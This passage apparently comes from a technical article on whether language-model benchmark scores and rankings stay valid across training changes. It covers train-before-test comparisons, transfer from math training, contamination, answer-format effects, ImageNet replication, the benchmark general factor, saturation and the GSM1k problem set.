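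Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare their method to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared for the thin air. The organizers of later competitions let everyone train at altitude. The comparison has the same ambiguity as the method, because some runners may benefit more from altitude training than others, and you can't tell from a race held afterward how much of their speed came from that benefit and how much they had before the training.

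How much a model can learn from practice depends on what the practice contains. Alignment without an answer key supplies almost no new information, so it can mostly bring out what a model could already do some of the time. Multiple-choice questions from other tests teach little of the knowledge that MMLU tests. Learning is a much more plausible part of the result when the practice contains hundreds of thousands of math problems and solutions.

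Zhang and colleagues offer another argument that the ability was there before fine-tuning. They first ranked the models by how well they predicted new text from Wikipedia and two other sites. Among base models, this ranking agreed well (0.78) with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning, so fine-tuning alone didn't produce the later order. Among instruction-tuned models, the agreement was only 0.51, perhaps because instruction tuning makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text. But larger models also predict text better, so the result for base models could again reflect compute.

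*Evaluating Federated Pre-Training* (2026) found a different result when it compared models that all had 16 million parameters but were pretrained differently. The models differed in how well they predicted text, but their scores after fine-tuning on GLUE, a set of language tasks, didn't preserve those differences. Fine-tuning only the final part of each model preserved them better than fine-tuning all of it. Results from such small models are weak evidence about current ones, but the experiment shows that fine-tuning can hide differences as well as reveal them.

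*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) shows that differences between models that are hidden on a practiced task may still appear on unfamiliar ones. The study fine-tuned models of several sizes to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. On the kind of data used for training, the larger models' lead shrank to almost nothing (0.014 and 0.026 in two comparisons). On experiments the models hadn't seen, the larger models kept most of their lead (0.104 and 0.172). A researcher who tested the models only on the practiced task would have concluded that size hardly mattered.

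Equal scores on MMLU after equal practice show that older and newer models can reach the same level on that task, but not that they would do equally well on a task none of them had practiced. The comparison on five harder benchmarks comes closest to testing this, since the practice wasn't designed for them. The newer models kept part of their lead on two of the five.

*No Second Run* (2026), which describes a model with 30 billion parameters, explains that pretraining aims to leave room for later improvement, which no single score can reveal. The developers therefore fine-tuned unfinished versions of the model on small amounts of data and tracked a "learning aptitude" curve alongside the ordinary scores. Some versions that seemed to have stopped improving were still getting better by this measure.

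### Models that outsiders can't train

None of the train-before-test results above come from a leading commercial model. Companies often make it hard for outsiders to fine-tune their models, and the alignment method also requires access to a model's parameters. Zhang and colleagues list this as a limitation but blame the companies for it. Outsiders can still put worked examples in the prompt, though in their study this produced less than half of the improvement.

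The effects could be smaller or larger at the frontier. Leading models have had so much practice with multiple-choice questions and school math that a little more would probably change nothing. But developers also train on private collections of tasks, such as long coding jobs, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues warn that evaluators may be unable to correct for practice on material they can't obtain. Majority voting doesn't help with coding either, because two correct programs can look different. Leading models are also closer in ability than the 61 models above, so the high average agreement for those models is a poor guide to the frontier.

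*On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) provides partial evidence on larger models, with 4 billion to a trillion parameters. The base models' scores on multiple-choice knowledge tests correlated only weakly with how well their instruction-tuned versions gave medical advice. Another test checked whether a base model assigned a higher probability to an answer that met every item on a checklist than to one that failed some items. Its results correlated above 0.9 with the tuned versions' scores on open-ended tasks. Large base models therefore differ in ways that predict their later performance, and ordinary benchmarks can miss these differences. But each developer tuned its own models, so the later scores reflect both the base models' potential and unequal amounts of practice.

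In *No Second Run*, the developers fine-tuned their model and its rivals on identical data. Their model ranked behind Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and ahead of two others, both before and after this training. However, the developers warn that base scores don't preserve rankings after further training, and the comparison includes too few models to show whether rankings generally hold.

### Potential and performance as released

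Zhang and colleagues reply to the objection about learning that a model's potential and its performance as released are useful for different decisions. They don't propose to replace ordinary testing. A company that plans to adapt a model to its own work should care about how good the model can become, whether the improvement comes from ability or from quick learning. Someone who will use the model as released should look at its ordinary score, since the user still gets a failed answer when the model misunderstands the format.

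In medical diagnosis, a model's scores before and after alignment can differ widely. Wang and Heckel tested models on hospital cases, giving them the patient's history, examination findings, laboratory results and imaging reports all at once. MedGemma-3-4B, a small medical model, got 69.4% of the diagnoses right as released and 86% after alignment. The small general model Gemma-3-1B went from 21.9%, which is worse than guessing, to 42.3%. A hospital could expect the lower score from either model as released, but if its own cases and records resembled those in the benchmark, it could aim for the higher score by training the model.

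Comparing models after equal training is less helpful to someone who wants to know whether newer models reason better than older ones. An ordinary score reflects both reasoning and practice, while a score after equal training reflects both reasoning and the capacity to learn, and may hide differences that would appear on unfamiliar tasks. If a newer model leads on both scores, practice with the format probably doesn't explain its lead. If it leads only before the extra training, the next step is to find out whether what it practiced also helps with tasks it didn't practice.

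## When training raises one score, do related scores rise too?

Transfer is improvement on a task that a model didn't practice. If two benchmarks measure the same capability, training that improves that capability should raise both scores, even when the training material resembles only one of the benchmarks. Checking for transfer is a stronger test than correlating the two scores across existing models, because researchers choose what changes.

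### What a single factor predicts

VanderWeele and Vansteelandt (2020), in *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation*, turn this idea into an equation. Suppose a treatment, such as extra training, can affect two benchmarks only through the factor they share. Then

effect on benchmark 1 / loading 1 = effect on benchmark 2 / loading 2,

with both effects in standard deviations. In the earlier three-benchmark example, GSM8K had a loading of 0.87 and Winogrande 0.79. If training raises GSM8K by 0.87 standard deviations, it should raise Winogrande by 0.79. If Winogrande doesn't move, the factor can't be the only route from training to scores, however well it reproduces the correlations.

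If training raises a model's GSM8K score but not its score on a related benchmark, the two may still share an ability. GSM8K may also depend on a skill of its own, and the training may have improved only that skill. A rise in both scores is only weak evidence of a shared ability, because training can teach two separate skills at once, or a format that raises both scores. Transfer experiments are therefore better at showing that one score can rise without the other than at showing that two benchmarks measure the same thing.

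### Choosing pretraining text to match a benchmark

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* offers a particularly clean test, because it changes what models read while keeping their size and the amount of text fixed. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), researchers compared 10 million web documents with a benchmark's training examples. They then trained a classifier to recognize the most similar documents, and kept the top tenth of a much larger collection. For each target benchmark, they trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 140 billion tokens of the chosen text. Here are some of the scores for two targets:

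| Benchmark | Text matched to Winogrande | Text matched to MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Winogrande | 72.2 | 69.7 |
| HellaSwag | 59.8 | 50.8 |
| Lambada (predict a passage's last word) | 75.7 | 59.2 |
| MMLU | 27.7 | 53.0 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 69.2 | 78.6 |

Switching the target from Winogrande to MMLU raised scores on the two knowledge tests and lowered scores on the three language tests. A change in a single factor with positive loadings would have moved all five scores in the same direction. Yet HellaSwag correlated 0.61 with a part of MMLU in Ilić and Gignac's sample, where the models varied widely in size.

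The MMLU result needs some caution, since 27.7% is barely above guessing and part of the rise may come from learning to handle the format. Each model trained on the same amount of text, so more MMLU-like text meant less text of other kinds. The lower language scores therefore don't show that the MMLU-like text itself did damage.

Even when two tests both measured knowledge, training on text matched to one could leave the score on the other low. Text matched to TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, gave a score of 42.2 on MMLU. But text matched to MMLU gave only 25.3 on TriviaQA, about the same as text matched to Lambada (25.5) and far below the 48.8 from text matched to TriviaQA.

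The researchers also trained a model to target ten standard benchmarks at once, then tested it on 39 others. The models had 7 billion parameters and were trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

| How the text was chosen | Ten standard benchmarks | 39 other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| To match the ten | 66.5 | 44.2 |
| To match the 39 | 65.0 | 46.4 |
| DCLM-Baseline, an existing filter | 64.8 | 46.3 |

Someone who saw only the first column of scores would choose the model that does worst in the second. The same reversal occurred with another collection of web text. But as the researchers added more of the 39 benchmarks to the target, scores on the ten untargeted ones stayed flat at first and then rose.

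### Training on mathematics alone

Pretraining on different text changes nearly everything a model learns. Training an existing model further on one subject is a narrower intervention. Researchers usually choose mathematics because a program can check the answers.

Huan, Li and colleagues audited more than 20 open reasoning models in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) and found that many had improved at math without improving elsewhere. Gains generally transferred better in models trained by reinforcement learning than in fine-tuned ones, but the models also differed in size, data and starting point.

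For a fairer comparison, Huan and colleagues trained versions of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same set of about 47,000 math problems, using either fine-tuning on correct solutions from a larger Qwen model or reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. The table gives average scores on four tests of each kind. For fine-tuning, it shows the version that did better at math.

| Tests | Before training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
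|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Other tasks | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 for other reasoning after reinforcement learning, but the four scores it lists average 51.0.)

Most of the gain in other reasoning came from ACPBench, a planning test on which the original model scored only 10.7. Reinforcement learning also raised the average of the other three tests by 9.5 points, but fine-tuning raised it by just 0.9, so nearly all of the fine-tuned model's transfer was on ACPBench.

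The large drop on other tasks may not reflect a loss of ability either. HaluEval asks for a yes-or-no judgment on whether a text contains made-up information, so guessing should score about 50%. The fine-tuned model scored 2.3%, which suggests that it rarely gave an answer in the expected form.

Reinforcement learning also changed the model less than fine-tuning did. Huan and colleagues measured how far the model's next-token probabilities moved on IFEval, a test of following instructions. The shift, measured as KL divergence, was 0.019 after reinforcement learning and 0.283 after one version of fine-tuning. This is likely because reinforcement learning trains the model on its own attempts, while fine-tuning trains it to write like another model.

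Whether training on math raises other scores can depend on the model as well as the training method. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same math data. Reinforcement learning improved both models at math, but on many other tasks one model's score rose while the other's fell. Fine-tuning made Gemma worse at everything outside math, while Qwen improved on some tests of knowledge and planning. The example solutions used for fine-tuning came from a Qwen model, so they probably suited Qwen better.

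Cheng and colleagues explain this by distinguishing between choosing a strategy and carrying it out. Reinforcement learning makes a model use strategies that earned rewards more often, which helps on a new task only if they work there too. Across 16 answers to each of 240 questions, the trained Qwen model used an average of 2.66 distinct strategies per question, down from 3.24. If this account is right, transfer between two benchmarks depends partly on which strategies the model tended to use before training, so one model's results may not hold for another.

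### Transfer between subjects

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 open models trained by reinforcement learning with the models they started from. Average accuracy rose by 2.87 percentage points in the subjects the training covered and fell by 3.19 points in other subjects, but the changes varied greatly between models. Outside its training domain, the 7-billion-parameter version of one coding model lost 23 points, while the 14-billion-parameter version gained 24.

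To control the training, Hu and colleagues trained three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 40,000 problems each: one on math, one on code, and one on knowledge-heavy questions from other subjects. Math training also helped with code. Neither math nor code training helped with questions about law, medicine and finance. Knowledge training raised math scores but lowered scores on knowledge tests, perhaps because "knowledge" covers subjects with little in common.

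The effect of math training again depended on the starting model. It lowered scores outside math by 1.8 points for this model but raised them by 1.4 points for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) found that the pattern of transfer also depends heavily on which subject a model practices.

Training on one kind of task can substantially raise scores on another. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) further trained a 7-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles alone, with no math problems. The share of hard competition problems it could solve in repeated attempts rose from 16% to 36%. Fine-tuning on puzzles produced part of that gain, which is another exception to the idea that only reinforcement learning transfers.

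### When random rewards raise a score

A transfer experiment assumes that training improved the first capability. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) showed in *Spurious Rewards* that this assumption can fail. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning with random rewards, which carry no information about which answers are right. Its accuracy on MATH500 still rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 when they rewarded correct answers. Rewarding only the answer's format raised accuracy by 13.8 points, and rewarding incorrect answers raised it by 24.1.

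Random rewards can change which existing habits a model uses, but they can't teach it mathematics. The training algorithm limits how far each update can shift the model's probabilities, and Shao and colleagues show that this limit can favor behavior that was already common. One such behavior, reasoning in computer code without running it, rose from 65% of answers to over 90%. Random rewards often didn't help Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models, which may lack equally useful habits.

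Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, blame contamination instead. When they gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH500 problem, it completed the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems. Llama 3.1 8B did so for 3.8%. Neither model did so for any problem in a newer set.

Wu and colleagues then generated long arithmetic problems that Qwen couldn't have seen and trained it on those. Correct rewards produced steady gains, while random rewards gave no reliable improvement. This supports the contamination account, but the arithmetic problems also leave less choice of method than competition problems do, so random rewards may have had fewer useful habits to strengthen.

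*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) attributes the gains to the training algorithm. Its researchers used training problems that they believe Qwen hadn't seen, but the test questions could still have leaked. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) describes layers inside Qwen that seem to trigger memorized answers. But it finds those layers by assuming that a question had leaked if Qwen's answer went from wrong to right during training, which assumes much of what it sets out to explain. Both accounts could be true, since the algorithm could strengthen both memorized answers and useful habits.

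Part of the gain also came from a low starting point. Wu and colleagues found that the untrained Qwen model scored lower with Qwen's official chat format than without it, and much of the improvement only brought the model back to the higher score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu found a similar problem when they compared the scores reported in reinforcement learning papers with official or standardized results.

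If a model's MATH500 score rises because the model recalls answers, the training hasn't improved the capability the test is meant to measure. Researchers then can't use the lack of improvement on another test to judge whether the two tests share a capability. They first need to confirm that the model also improved on new problems of the same kind as those in MATH500.

### Transfer of an answer format

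Related scores can rise together because the benchmarks share an answer format, even if the model's underlying capability hasn't improved. Math training often teaches models to put the final answer in a box, using a typesetting command, and some scoring programs check only the box. If a model writes "The correct answer is B" before training and puts B in a box afterward, such a program would count this as an improvement, although the answer is the same.

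In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) measured how much of a reported gain comes from answer format by scoring the same outputs twice, once with programs from public code and once with a program that also reads answers stated in the text. On 500 school science questions, math training raised one model's accuracy by 30.6 points when only boxed answers were read, but by 9.8 points when scored with Lyu's program. Across four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models and three multiple-choice benchmarks, 82% of the reported gain came from format, or 77% when other language models read the answers instead.

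The 82% figure isn't an estimate of how much published transfer is illusory, because Lyu chose the prompts and sometimes used scoring programs on benchmarks whose makers don't use them. With a 32-billion-parameter pair, format accounted for only about 2% of the gain (95% interval −19% to 20%). The larger model boxed its answers when asked even before the extra training.

Training can also raise a related score when the original model has little trouble with answer format. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on counterexamples to mathematical claims raised GSM8K accuracy from 83% to 88%, though the training data contained no GSM8K problems. With fine-tuning alone, accuracy was 82%. The paper attributes the gain to reasoning because the original model already formatted its GSM8K answers correctly.

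### From checkable answers to open-ended ones

Many chatbot requests have no single right answer that a program could check. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) therefore varied both the prompts and the source of rewards. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 math problems or chat requests, with rewards from either an answer checker or a reward model, which predicts how much people would like a response. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a judge model picks the response over a reference answer, adjusted for length.

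| Training | MATH500 | HumanEval (coding) | AlpacaEval 2 (chat) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Math, answer checker | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Math, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

Math training with a checker also raised the AlpacaEval chat score, from 4.3 to 29.9. Chat training raised it to 61.2 and had almost the same effect on math and coding as the math training did. The trained models therefore had similar math scores but very different chat scores, so a math benchmark would be a poor guide to which of them gives better open-ended answers.

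The similar gains in math and coding are harder to interpret. Training on just 1,000 chat requests raised the coding score to 83.5, which seems too few to teach much programming. More likely, training brought out abilities that the original model used unreliably. Better formatting explains little of the math gain, because only 1.8% of the original model's responses on MATH500 were correctly reasoned but badly formatted. Reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to about 20%.

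The size of the chat gap depends on the judge. With a second judge model, the scores were 8.9 after math training and 21.9 after chat training, though the order stayed the same.

### How far these results reach

Nearly all of this evidence comes from open models with between 1.5 billion and 32 billion parameters. Leading developers train much larger models on many subjects, and readers can't tell from a finished model's benchmark score which part of the training produced it. Hu and colleagues, for example, cite scores of 100% on the AIME 2025 math competition for Gemini 3 Pro and 81% on a coding benchmark for Claude Opus 4.5. To measure transfer between math and coding, a developer would have to report scores on both before and after training on only one.

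Leading models' progress on Epoch AI's secret game suggests that some improvement spreads to unfamiliar tasks. GPT-6 Astra is ahead in math but behind in software engineering, which suggests that improvement spreads unevenly. This evidence is indirect, because neither observation isolates the effect of one kind of training.

Model size could change the results in either direction. Stronger models may have fewer format problems, judging by Lyu's 32-billion-parameter pair, but that is only one pair. When Hu and colleagues compared different sizes of the same model, gains in the trained subjects grew more with size than gains elsewhere.

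### What each outcome implies

Suppose researchers train a model on material for benchmark A, then test it on both A and B.

| Outcome | What it implies about A and B | Other explanations to check |
|---|---|---|
| Both scores rise in proportion to their loadings | They may measure one capability | The training taught two skills, or a format both tests use |
| Both rise, but B's gain disappears when a better program reads the answers | They share a format; the gain is no evidence of a shared capability | The new program misses some of the trained model's answers |
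| A rises and B stays the same | A's score can rise without whatever B measures | The model memorized A's answers, or B is too noisy, too easy or too hard to show a gain |
| A rises and B falls | One shared factor can't explain both changes | The model stopped answering B in the expected form |
| Training for A raises B, but training for B doesn't raise A | B may use a skill that A requires along with others | One set of training material was better than the other |
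| Both rise after random rewards | Little, because the rewards taught nothing about either task | The training strengthened old habits or recalled answers |
| Both rise in one model, but only A rises in another | Their relation depends on the model as well as the tests | The two models started with different habits or training |

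## Have rankings held from one generation of models to the next?

Transfer experiments change the training of one model at a time, but developers have also changed how they build nearly all models several times. The record of those changes provides another check on whether benchmark results last. A model's score on an equivalent test could last, as could the ranking of models and the pattern of correlations among benchmarks.

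Scores, rankings and correlations between benchmarks don't always change together. A new test can lower every model's score by ten points without changing their order. Two leading models can swap places on one benchmark while the correlations between benchmarks hardly change. Math and coding scores can also become less correlated among newer models, even if a fresh set of math questions would rank those models in the same order as the old one.

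### ImageNet: lower scores, same order

The longest record comes from image recognition, where researchers competed on the same ImageNet test pictures for nearly a decade. They could have been tuning their models to those pictures without getting better at recognizing objects in general.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked this by building a new test set the way the original team had. They took 10,000 pictures from the same photo site and a similar period, and paid workers to check the labels under the original instructions. They did much the same for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny images. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10, but the order barely changed. Here are five of the more than 60 ImageNet models:

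| Model | Original accuracy (%) | New accuracy (%) | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5 | 72.2 | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2 | 61.9 | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 64 | 64 |

Later models lost slightly less accuracy on the new pictures than earlier ones did. Each extra point on the old test went with about 1.1 points on the new one for ImageNet, and 1.7 for CIFAR-10. If researchers had been fitting their models to the old pictures, the later models should have lost the most, because they came after more rounds of tuning.

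That is good evidence against heavy overfitting but weaker evidence against mild overfitting, because the result depends on the scale used to measure performance. The best CIFAR-10 model's odds of a correct answer fell slightly more than the weakest model's (by a factor of 2.9, compared with 2.2).

Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to slightly harder pictures. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) traced much of it to how the team had matched new pictures to old ones, using the share of workers who agreed with each picture's label. When only a few workers rate a picture, unanimous agreement is partly luck, so the new pictures were harder to recognize than their ratings implied. Correcting for this left only about 3.6 of the 11.7 points unexplained. A small flaw in assembling a test can therefore lower scores by several points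 and leave the ranking almost intact.

Both ImageNet test sets contained the same kinds of pictures, and all the models had trained on ImageNet. In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) built a dataset the same size as ImageNet from web pictures in 1,000 categories unrelated to ImageNet's, selecting the pictures by their captions without human labelers. They then trained nine well-known architectures on it from scratch, with an equal tuning budget for each. Accuracy ranged from about 40% to 60%, compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet, but the nine architectures ranked in exactly the same order on both datasets.

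The nine designs span most of a decade of progress, so many of the gaps between them were large. Salaudeen and Hardt also warn against extending the result to the use of benchmarks as measures of a model's capabilities. They showed only that better architectures stay better when all of them are trained on the same new data.

### Hardt's argument about rankings

Moritz Hardt, who also co-wrote the train-before-test study, draws on this history in his essay *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. He argues that rankings are benchmarks' main contribution to science, because accuracy figures don't carry over even between similar datasets. The ImageNet rankings were largely rankings of methods, because ImageNet supplied the training images as well as the test. A higher score therefore usually meant a better design or training procedure.

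Hardt thinks language models have weakened this basis for trusting rankings, for three reasons. The most important here is that developers choose their own training data, so a worse model can rank higher because its training prepared it more for the test. Giving every model the same fine-tuning before testing, as Zhang and colleagues did in their experiments, partly corrects for this.

Rankings can also change because leaderboards now combine many tasks into one ranking, which creates the same problems as combining votes in an election. Suppose a leaderboard averages each model's rank over three tasks. Model A beats model B on the first two and loses on the third, so A leads with an average rank of 1.33 to B's 1.67. Then two weak models are added. They rank last on the first two tasks but between B and A on the third, which pushes A down to fourth on that task. A's average is now 2.0 and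 B's is still 1.67, so B leads although neither model has changed. Averaging scores instead of ranks avoids this flaw but gives more weight to tasks with widely spread scores.

Hardt's last reason is that models are surpassing the people who grade them. Models used as judges favor their own answers, and when the judge is no better than the model it grades, even the best statistical correction helps no more than doubling the number of human labels would.

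Hardt considers today's benchmarks fundamentally broken but fixable, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026).

### Has the general factor weakened?

The correlations among benchmarks can also change over time. Krakauer tracked them through the first principal component's share of the variance, using 14 benchmarks and 39 models released from February 2019 to December 2025. More than half of the possible scores were missing, so the longest comparison uses only four benchmarks (MMLU, GSM8K, MATH and the coding test HumanEval) and the 22 models with scores on all of them.

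Krakauer first added the models in order of release and recalculated the share each time. It stayed above 90% throughout, with a peak of 95.5% in early 2024 and a final value of 93.3%. But this method keeps the early, weak models in the sample, which props up the correlations. Krakauer therefore also analyzed four periods separately:

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component's share |
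|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Models kept improving on all these benchmarks, so the "fall" in the title of Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* refers to the share, not to ability. Krakauer's explanation is that developers followed the same recipe in the second period, training ever larger models on more data, and then began to specialize in areas such as long chains of reasoning and tool use.

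This is plausible, but 22 models are too few to establish it. The 64% in the last row comes from only four models. With so few, four unrelated benchmarks would give a first component of about 60% on average by chance. Krakauer acknowledges that this period has too few models to test, and a permutation test found no second factor in any of the larger groups.

The drop from the second period to the third has more data behind it, but not much. With samples of this size, a gap as large as the one between 0.90 and 0.73 would occur by chance about 40% of the time for a single pair of benchmarks. Averaging over six pairs reduces this noise only somewhat, because every pair includes the same few models.

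Krakauer argues that the time trend can't explain this drop, because models released within six months of each other show almost no trend. The third period does last about six months, but the second lasts 13. If models came out at a steady rate, the variance in release dates would be (13/6)², or 4.7, times as large in the second period. If the benchmarks share only general progress over time, a correlation of 0.90 in the second period means 9 parts shared variance to 1 part noise. With the same noise in the third period, the shared variance falls to 9/4.7, or 1.9, and the correlation falls to 1.9/2.9, or 0.66. The shorter period could therefore produce the whole drop without any specialization.

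### Older and newer models in one larger sample

Desai and colleagues had more models and had run every test themselves. They split their 53 models into 27 released before October 2024 and 26 released later, then recalculated nine of their main results in each half. Eight held in both. These are some of them:

| Result | Older models | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| How much more capability benchmarks with the same label agree than safety benchmarks do | 0.21 | 0.38 |
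| Average correlation between refusal and over-refusal benchmarks | −0.51 | −0.30 |
| How much better shared use of a judge model predicts agreement than a shared label does | 0.43 | 0.84 |
| How much more closely BBQ accuracy tracks reasoning benchmarks than bias benchmarks | 0.12 | 0.18 |

The ninth result was for an over-refusal benchmark. In both halves of the sample, this benchmark still fitted its own label better than any capability label (by 0.38 and 0.36). Its confidence interval included zero only after the sample was halved.

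The direction of these results is fairly stable, though some of the sizes changed a good deal. The split doesn't test Krakauer's claim directly, because the strength of the general factor in each half isn't reported. It also separates models by date, not by training method. Only a few of the newer models, such as OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, were built mainly for long reasoning, and many were small open models trained in much the same way as the older ones.

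### How saturation changes correlations and rankings

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score close to its ceiling and it can no longer reliably tell them apart. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured this for 60 text benchmarks with an index based on the gap between the first and fifth models:

index = e^(−(gap / standard error of the gap)²).

The index is near 1 when the gap is small compared with random error. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 scored at least 0.7, which Akhtar and colleagues call high saturation. The share was 43% among benchmarks less than two years old and 55% among those more than five years old, though the trend with age was not statistically significant by itself. Benchmarks with private test questions were no less saturated than public ones, but only four benchmarks had private questions.

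The index classes benchmarks as saturated rather easily. To keep very large tests from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues treat a test of n questions as if it had only √n. Suppose the top model scores 92% on 1,000 questions and the fifth-best scores 88%. The index is 0.75, which counts as high saturation, even though the gap is three standard errors by the ordinary formula. The index is also lower for larger tests with the same gap, which affects their finding that larger tests are less saturated.

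Saturation can lower the correlation between two benchmarks that measure exactly the same thing. Suppose each has 500 questions and every model has the same true accuracy on both. The only noise comes from the choice of questions, so the correlation between them equals their reliability:

| | Average accuracy | Spread of true accuracy (standard deviation) | Random error | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
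| Before saturation | 60% | 10 points | 2.2 points | 0.95 |
| After saturation | 95% | 1 point | 1.0 point | 0.51 |

Rankings are also less reliable in the second row, where a model that is truly one point better than its rival would still rank below it about 23% of the time. A researcher who saw only the two correlations might conclude that the abilities had become less closely related. The same effect could have contributed to Krakauer's falling correlations, since leading models passed 90% on one benchmark after another in those years.

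Top models' scores can also bunch together well below the ceiling, which Akhtar and colleagues call stagnation. The ranking then carries almost no information, but the benchmark may start to separate models again in the next generation if training changes, for example to produce reasoning models or models that use tools.

### Four axes instead of one

Developers often stop running saturated benchmarks, so old and new models may have few tests in common. The Epoch Capabilities Index can still place them on a single scale, but a single scale works badly when different tasks are hard for different groups. For example, most people do very well on ARC-AGI's visual puzzles and barely better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models show the reverse pattern.

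An extension of the index from 2026 therefore uses multidimensional IRT to give every model, and several groups of people, four abilities. The names of the four axes come from the benchmarks that depend on them most:

- fluid intelligence: abstract and visual puzzles such as ARC-AGI-2;
- scientific knowledge and reasoning: science questions and research-level math;
- agentic capabilities: long jobs such as freelance projects and software engineering;
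- legacy question answering: older tests such as BoolQ and OpenBookQA.

The four-axis version predicts left-out scores much better than a single scale does. But the data fill only 6% of the table, about six scores per test-taker. Without extra assumptions, repeated runs produced different sets of axes. Getting one set required assuming that experts are at least as able as average people on every axis, and that each new release in a model family probably improves on the last. Even then, four of ten runs placed the human groups and some older models differently.

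The legacy axis shows how comparisons between generations can go wrong. Nobody has tested models released after mid-2024 on the benchmarks that most clearly define this axis, so a current model's position on it comes mostly from the assumption that new releases improve. The axis may reflect a real skill, or just which tests were popular when the older models came out.

### Forecasting across a change in training

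*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), by researchers from LASR Labs and several other institutions, tested whether the way a model solves easy questions reveals how well it will do on hard ones. A judge model compared pairs of correct solutions. The researchers used models from one half-year to estimate how the judge's verdicts related to ability, then predicted the ability of models from the next half-year.

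The predictions were good for models from late 2025 and early 2026. Their average squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for guessing the earlier models' average. The error didn't grow when the new models were far more capable than the old ones.

The forecasts failed in early 2025, when the earlier models were from late 2024 and the new ones included the first wave of reasoning models. In mathematics, the error was 0.24 for three models like the earlier ones and 6.20 for five reasoning models. The forecasts underestimated every reasoning model's ability, by 2.1 to 3.0 units. In the simplest IRT model, this means that a reasoning model forecast to have a 50% chance of answering a question correctly would really have an 89% to 95% chance. Hiding the models' written reasoning from the judge reduced the error only to 3.37, so the extra text doesn't fully explain the failure.

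This evidence covers only one subject and eight models, and the forecasts came from written solutions instead of benchmark scores. But the comparison is unusually direct, because the same method applied to the same half-year worked for conventionally trained models and failed for the others. A forecasting method can therefore keep working as models become more capable, yet fail when developers train them differently.

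A long record of stable rankings is less reassuring than it looks, because the number of major changes in training matters more than the number of models, and there have been only a few such changes. Even if rankings had held through three in a row, the record would be statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to 63% per change.

The past stability of rankings justifies some confidence that a model far ahead on many benchmarks will stay ahead on new tests of the same kind. It gives much less reason to trust a narrow lead, or to assume that a given score will mean the same thing for a model trained in a new way.

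## How can a benchmark be kept valid as training changes?

The second ImageNet test set inspired a similar check on GSM8K. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems that people wrote for the data company Scale AI without help from language models.

### New and private questions

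Before attributing lower GSM1k scores to leaked GSM8K questions, the researchers had to rule out that the new problems were simply harder. People who tried to pick out the one GSM1k problem among five succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 problems from GSM1k and 4.1 from GSM8K. Two models trained on text from before GSM8K existed also did about equally well on both.

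Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems. The Phi and Mistral families did worse at almost every size, while the leading models of 2024 showed little or no drop. At 80% accuracy, chance alone can produce a gap of about 3 points between two tests of this size, so gaps of two or three points mean little. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems, so it hadn't only memorized answers.

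A test like GSM1k detects contamination but not training on the test task. Such training seems to explain newer models' 19-point lead on GSM8K, and it would probably have helped them on GSM1k too. Train-before-test deals with that problem, but only for models that outsiders can train.

New questions also take a lot of work to produce. The writers produced 2,108 problems to get 1,205 that passed every check and matched GSM8K. The questions are hard to keep secret too, because testing a company's model usually means sending them to the company's servers. Scale AI kept some problems in reserve in case of leaks.

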